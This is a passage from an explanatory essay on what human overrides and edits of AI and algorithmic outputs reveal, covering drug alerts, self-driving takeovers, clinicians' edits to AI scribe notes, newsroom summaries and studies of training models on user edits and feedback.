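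But the log was misleading, because doctors had often cancelled a prescription after an alert and then ordered the same drug again. When Park and colleagues counted any repeat within 48 hours as an override, the override rate in their sample rose from 52 to 93 percent. By this count, doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (96 percent) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54 percent). Unlike their first clicks, their final decisions therefore differed between relevant and irrelevant alerts.

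Park and colleagues chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, so the sample was not typical. The experts also disagreed fairly often about which alerts were relevant. Still, the difference between the two counts is a good reason to check what reviewers do after the first click.

### Takeovers in self-driving cars

Taking over from a self-driving car is a clear form of override, and California long required companies testing such cars to report it. Their annual reports counted disengagements, when the self-driving mode ended because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take control for safety. The number of miles driven per disengagement looks like a measure of competence.

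Such figures were not comparable between companies. Drivers have fewer reasons to take over on an empty motorway than in a crowded city, and some companies may tell them to take over sooner than others do. The definition also let companies judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. If two companies each drive 10,000 miles with 20 takeovers, one that counts all 20 as necessary reports 500 miles per disengagement, while one that counts only 5 reports 2,000.

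Selective labels are a problem here too. Once the driver has braked, nobody can observe whether the car would have braked by itself a moment later. A company can simulate what the car would have done, but the answer depends on how realistic the simulation is.

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. They expand data reporting and set mileage thresholds for testing and deployment, according to S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets*. They also tighten requirements for safety cases, which are documented arguments, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A safety case can draw on many kinds of evidence, so regulators who have one don't need to infer safety from takeovers alone.

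### Linking drafts to later results

A comparable study of AI drafts would record whether a reviewer accepted, edited or discarded each draft, and what happened afterward. The outcome could be a later bug fix or a decision to undo the change for code, or a correction or complaint for a visit note. *Will It Survive?* recorded part of this by tracking how long agents' code stayed in a project, though code can stay in a project without working. The SWE-chat researchers measured faults more directly by searching committed code for security flaws, but they did not establish whether the users' own changes had prevented any.

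Studies of drafts can largely avoid the selective labels problem that affects studies of defendants, because a rejected draft still exists and can be tested. Researchers can run rejected code through the same tests as the code that replaced it, or ask an expert to compare a rejected reply with the one the doctor sent. For an edited draft, they can test the versions before and after the edit. Tests and experts can still miss faults that would only have appeared in use.

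### Machine failure, private knowledge or human error

An override points to a machine failure when the AI had the information it needed and still got the answer wrong, or when a fault corrupted that information before it reached the AI. The hotline workers' response to underestimated scores is an example of the second kind, since the model would have given a higher score if the software had supplied the correct records. A reviewer who can see the correct information can catch such errors without being better at predicting than the machine.

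An override can be evidence that the reviewer knows something the machine was never meant to receive. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants at a car parts retailer reduced profits overall by overriding a data-driven tool's decisions. But they did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history, so the merchants probably knew things about demand that were not yet in the data.

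For drafts, researchers can separate private knowledge from machine failure by giving the AI the fact that the reviewer added and asking for a new draft. If the new draft is adequate, the first one failed for lack of information. If it is still wrong, the limit is more likely to be the model's ability.

Human error is the best explanation when overrides lead to worse results than the machine's advice would have. To look for its sources, Angelova and colleagues modelled the judges' decisions using only the information the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so they were probably adding useful private knowledge. The other judges did worse than their model, so whatever else they considered was mostly noise. These weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime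 while on release. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money.

Yet the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. A court with only a log of overrides could not have told the useful ones from the harmful ones. Even with outcome data, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did better than the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

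## Why reviewers change drafts, and what happens when models learn from the changes

People edit drafts for the same reasons they override risk scores. But they also put their name to the result, so they change wording they dislike and wording that might cause trouble with an insurer or a court.

Apart from the reviewer's own mistakes, edits have four main causes. The AI may have made a mistake despite having the information it needed, or it may have lacked a fact that the reviewer knew. The reviewer may prefer another style, or may change the wording to follow rules or avoid liability. Only edits of the first kind are direct evidence of the limits of the AI's ability. The others could occur even if the draft was the best anyone could have written from the same recording and instructions.

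### Five edits to one note

Suppose a man with diabetes sees a doctor about numb feet and brings his wife. An AI scribe records the visit and drafts a note, and the doctor makes five edits before signing it.

| Draft | Signed note | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| "He had a kidney transplant." | Deleted, because his wife had the transplant | AI error |
| – | "Vitamin B12 low." | Missing information: the result came after the visit |
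| "He has not noticed black stools." | "Denies melena." | Style |
| "Neuropathy due to diabetes." | "Neuropathy likely due to diabetes." | Liability, or AI error |
| – | "Discussed medication for nerve pain, patient prefers to wait." | Billing rules, or AI error |

Why the doctor added "likely" depends on what the doctor said in the room. If the doctor told the patient that diabetes was the cause, the draft was faithful and the doctor became more cautious in writing. If the doctor said "probably", the scribe recorded a guess as a fact. A lack of vitamin B12 can also cause numb feet, so the late test result may have prompted the edit.

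The last edit is ambiguous too. The scribe may have left out an important part of the conversation, or the doctor may have added it only because time spent on advice counts towards the bill. To classify these edits, a researcher would need the recording and probably the doctor's explanation as well as the two texts.

### What clinicians change, and the reasons they give

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, worked only from the texts of drafts and signed notes. These came from 200 visits at UC Irvine and covered 73 clinicians, 33 specialties and AI scribes from two companies. Eight coders labelled 713 edits by content, and one edit could have several labels. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0 percent of the edits, symptoms in 30.3 percent, medication in 27.3 percent and diagnoses in 25.9 percent. Terminology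 changes appeared in 11.6 percent and style changes in 7.2 percent.

These figures don't show that doctors mostly correct facts and rarely edit for style, because the labels describe what an edit was about. A doctor who deletes a repeated sentence about a blood test has made an edit about tests. "Style" covered only hedging (4.1 percent) and politeness (3.1 percent). There was no label for shortening or reorganising a note, although the researchers saw clinicians do both frequently, so the 7.2 percent must understate how often people edited for style. The coders also agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.57, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

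Guo and colleagues did not check whether the draft or the edit was correct. In one note, the clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, with a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative. If the scribe never received that result, the draft may have been a fair record of the visit. Misspelled names are similar, because the correct spelling is in the patient's record, which most scribes can't read. The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many drafts needed no change.

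For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, researchers asked 30 clinicians at the same hospital why they edit. Twenty-six wanted the note to look more professional or be quicker to read, 25 wanted to add the precision and detail their specialty expects, and 25 wanted to meet billing, legal or evidential standards. Only 17 mentioned protecting the record from errors such as misheard words or statements attributed to the wrong person.

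These figures count people, not edits, so a clinician who rewrites the style of every note and corrects a serious error once a month counts once for each aim. At least 27 of the 30 had used the scribe for more than 50 visits, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who tried it and gave up.

The clinicians' examples show that much of this editing is for readers outside the consulting room. A neurosurgeon explained that insurers approve some operations only if the note records enough weeks of physical therapy or similar treatment. Another specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", for legal protection in case the diagnosis was wrong. A capable model could follow both conventions if told about them, so these edits may show that an instruction was missing.

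Other edits add information that the scribe's recording could not capture. A patient may point at a sore spot without naming it, so the recording contains only "it hurts here". Several clinicians now say the location aloud so that it gets into the draft. If the next draft names the correct location, the earlier edits came from missing information. The researchers didn't measure whether speaking this way reduced editing. Clinicians also add that the patient denied having certain symptoms. Since those answers are in the recording, leaving them out is a failure of the scribe, or at least a poor default setting.

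### More hedging, or just more words

Doctors' preference for cautious wording also shows up in a much larger set of notes. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections for 536 terms related to certainty, such as "likely" and "maybe". They focused on sentences that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 sections, the rewording added such terms where there had been none, and in 3,135 it removed them all. The total number of terms rose from 6,990 to 10,381. The most common swap was "likely" to "possibly".

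But the reworded text also got longer, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. By a rough calculation from these averages, hedging terms made up 2.9 percent of the words before editing and 3.0 percent afterwards, so clinicians added them almost in proportion to the rest of the text. The list of terms also includes "or" and "if", which any longer text will probably contain more often. Edits add hedging more often than they remove it, but this is weaker evidence that the drafts were overconfident than it first appears.

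Zhou and colleagues scored each change of terms by whether it made the text more or less certain. By this measure, clinicians made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. A scribe that hedged every diagnosis would probably avoid some edits but cause others.

### A newsroom and a climate report

Fixes are easier to interpret when the AI has all the relevant information. At the Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende, an AI writes short versions of finished articles, and the original reporters check them. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) reports an editor's guess that about one in ten of these versions needs a fix. The usual faults are clumsy grammar and a missing main point, and invented facts are very rare.

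The AI has the whole article, so the reporter seldom needs to add missing facts. The reporter also knows the article well enough to notice mistakes quickly. These fixes are therefore better evidence about the AI than most edits to a medical note, although people can disagree about an article's main point. The figure is still only a guess, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research centre.

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a second AI model checks suggested headlines and search terms before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the checking model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. Journalists' edits would therefore reflect how well the two models work together, without revealing most of the first model's mistakes.

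A longer document leaves more room for judgement. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant to write a report on a system of Atlantic currents that helps regulate the climate. Of the 131 sentences in the AI's draft, 123 (93.9 percent) had a counterpart in the final report. But 168 of the report's 288 sentences (58.3 percent) had no counterpart in the draft.

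The 93.9 percent retention rate counted a draft sentence as retained if the final text had a sentence on the same theme, even if the scientists had reversed its meaning. The scientists contradicted the draft's claim of full scientific consensus that the currents are weakening and lowered the stated confidence that humans are responsible from medium to low, but both sentences could still have counted as retained.

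The new sentences are also hard to interpret. Some added evidence that the draft had missed, including data suggesting that the currents had been more stable than previously thought. The assistant could draw on about 1,660 papers on the subject, so if these studies were among them, it failed to pick them out. However, the scientists also more than doubled the report's length, and they may have added some sentences only because they wanted a longer report. They did not write all the new text themselves, since the assistant generated about 80 percent of the revisions at their request.

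### Sorting 30,000 edited notes

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of edits. Several of them worked for the scribe company Abridge. They studied the assessment and treatment plan section of notes from 30,000 visits across more than 50 specialties, all drafted by a commercial scribe between 2023 and 2026.

Jeong and colleagues first used a language model to divide each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes to the text that have a single intention, and to describe the likely intention behind each one. If a clinician changes "fever and cough" to "fever" and turns the paragraph into a list, that makes two atomic edits, because the reasons differ. The researchers then grouped similar intentions and combined the patterns with earlier research to define three axes.

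- **Clinical or non-clinical:** whether the edit changes the medical content. Clinical edits correct an error, add something missing, cut unneeded detail, make a statement more specific or change how certain it is.
- **Grounded or ungrounded:** whether the information given to the AI supports a clinical edit. An ungrounded edit adds facts or judgement from elsewhere.
- **Global or personal:** whether most clinicians would make the edit, or only those with a particular preference.

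In the note about the numb feet, deleting the mention of the transplant is a clinical, grounded and global edit. Adding the vitamin result is clinical and probably global, but ungrounded. Jeong and colleagues count a switch from lay to medical terms as clinical, so replacing "black stools" with "melena" is a clinical edit even though it looks stylistic. Their axes therefore don't match the four reasons exactly.

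They estimate that over 45 percent of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. An automatic tagger flagged 57 percent of notes, and one of the researchers confirmed 80 percent of 20 randomly chosen visits, which gives 0.57 × 0.80, or 45.6 percent. With so small a sample, the true share confirmed could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, which would put the estimate between 32 and 54 percent. The estimate could also be too low because it leaves out notes with ungrounded edits that the tagger missed.

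Because the figure counts notes rather than individual edits, the share of ungrounded edits may be far smaller. If each edit independently had a 6 percent chance of being ungrounded, 46 percent of notes with ten edits would contain at least one ungrounded edit.

An ungrounded edit, such as adding the vitamin result, often shows that the AI lacked information, not ability. The draft was still inadequate, so the task may lie outside the competence boundary of the system the clinic was using. But the clinic could move that boundary without a better model, by connecting the scribe to the laboratory's records. Someone who treats every such edit as a model failure will underestimate what the model can do.

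Some ungrounded edits may reflect a limit in the model's ability, because the category includes judgement as well as facts. A specialist may draw a conclusion from the conversation that isn't stated outright, and the model wouldn't necessarily reach the same conclusion if it were given one more fact.

### Training a model on the edits

Edited drafts are appealing training material because each pairs what the AI wrote with what an expert accepted, but some edits add information the model never had. Suppose a developer trains a model to produce the signed note about the numb feet from the recording alone. The recording contains no vitamin result, so the model can match the signed note only by guessing one. After thousands of such examples, it may learn to add plausible test results that nobody measured.

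Jeong and colleagues tested this danger on simulated edits, because real ones are not public. They took 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records. Three small open models drafted a summary of each stay from the patient's earlier notes, except where the notes were too long for the model. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match a summary written by a clinician, first in medical content and then in style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable.

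The researchers trained each model on three versions of its own edited drafts. The first version kept all the edits, the second reversed the ungrounded ones, and the third reversed both the ungrounded and the personal ones. The table shows the results for the first version. Overlap measures how many medical terms a summary shares with the clinician's, and accuracy measures how well the patient's notes support the summary, on a scale from 1 to 5.

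| Model | Overlap before and after training | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.23 → 0.36 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 → 0.38 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.36 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

The summaries became more like a clinician's and less faithful to the record. A developer who measured only the overlap would have seen a clear improvement in all three models.

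When Jeong and colleagues reversed the ungrounded edits before training, the models kept much of the gain in overlap with little or no loss of accuracy. The more of these edits they reversed, the better supported the summaries became. Nurse practitioners found the same pattern when they compared summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained without ungrounded edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

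Reversing the personal edits too was less clearly useful. That version matched or beat the original model in only six of the ten stays, and beat it in five. The tagger agreed with experts on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, so it probably also discarded edits that most clinicians would have wanted. It agreed with clinicians in about 78 percent of cases on whether an edit was grounded.

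The experiment may exaggerate the harm from ungrounded edits. The simulated editor nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, while doctors using a real scribe at UC Davis typically changed 9 percent of the words. The database may also lack notes that the clinicians had, in which case some edits only appeared ungrounded.

The simulation was also too favorable, because its editor compared every draft with a finished summary and never got tired. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study corrected only about a third of planted errors. If a developer trained a model on real signed notes, any errors the doctors had missed would count as correct text. Filtering the edits wouldn't remove those errors, because nobody had edited them.

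### Learning a user's preferences

Edits that reflect personal taste are a nuisance for a model that serves everyone, but a personal writing assistant needs them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) introduces writing tasks in which a language model plays a user with hidden preferences, such as brief bullet points for one kind of article and question-and-answer form for another. The assistant has to infer these preferences from the user's edits.

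*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) adapts two of these tasks and compares three ways a model can learn from an edit. The model can imitate the edited text, learn only that the edited text is better than the draft, or learn to write drafts that users edit less. The paper analyses all three mathematically and tests the first two, along with two combinations.

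Some of the simulated users who supplied training data fixed everything they disliked, while others fixed only some of it each time. The test users always fixed everything. The table shows how much they edited, as a percentage of the response's length. The percentage can exceed 100 because a user may add more words than the response contained.

| Method | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
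|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 95 | 94 | 51 | 49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 54 | 93 | 42 | 45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 108 | 83 | 34 | 34 |
| Train on both at once | 21 | 36 | 34 | 49 |
| Switch between the trained models | 28 | 44 | 42 | 37 |

Imitation barely helped with summaries when the training users made only partial edits. A half-corrected summary is a poor example to copy, but it is still better than the draft, so comparing the two is informative. No method was best in every setting. Switching to whichever trained model needed the least editing had the smallest worst-case gap from the best result, though its lead over training on imitation and comparisons together was negligible.

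These results depend on simulated users who have no private test results or worries about lawsuits, and whose every edit serves a fixed preference that will matter again. Misra and colleagues assume that more editing means a worse response. That is close to true for such users but often false for the clinicians in Jeong and colleagues' data.

### Learning from replies

People using a chatbot usually reply to an answer instead of editing it. Someone who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" reveals what the first answer lacked without rating it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such feedback in two large collections of real conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting again from the original question, and then trained two older models on the results.

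With conversations from one collection, WildChat, using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. The model Vicuna scored 6.86 when the training answers drew on the complaints and 6.38 when they didn't. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, using the complaints lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it scored without the additional training. The second model, Mistral, showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that the requests in WildBench are clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

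Praise was an unreliable signal too. Some users thanked the chatbot for answering harmful requests that it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever people praised would reinforce those answers as well.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by swapping cause and effect, and collected 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. Two models then revised each answer with and without the feedback. An AI judge that knew what the feedback asked for checked whether the revision had solved the problem. The same AI, without that information, chose the better of the two revisions.

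| Answers and reviser | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Judge chose the revision with feedback when only it solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback clearly helped the models fix the answer it addressed, but the judge often failed to choose the fixed version. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an AI judged less accurately on the problems it could not solve without help. If this holds, AI evaluation will miss some of the benefit of human feedback in cases where people know something the model doesn't. The figures for real feedback are less certain, because human annotators and the AI agreed only weakly on which of those problems a revision had solved (a kappa of 0.24).

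Biased judges probably explain part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, who compared the rewritten answers using an automatic scoring model. Bias can't easily explain all of it, since the same AI judge graded MT-Bench and WildBench and the complaints helped on only one of them. The two teams also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues tested whether training on many complaints improves a model's answers to new questions. A complaint can be very useful for repairing one answer but teach the model little about answering other questions.

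The two studies also selected feedback differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI to discard feedback that suited only one person, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and kept just 48 percent of the cases. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, so their models may have learned to apply one person's preferences to everyone.

The revisions made without feedback also help show where a model's competence ends. Without being told what was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash solved 70 percent of the problems that real users had complained about. Other models had written most or all of those answers, so the figure doesn't show that a model can repair its own work. A hospital or software company could test that by asking its AI to improve its own draft before showing it the reviewer's edit. If the AI makes the same correction as the reviewer, it was already able to fix the fault.
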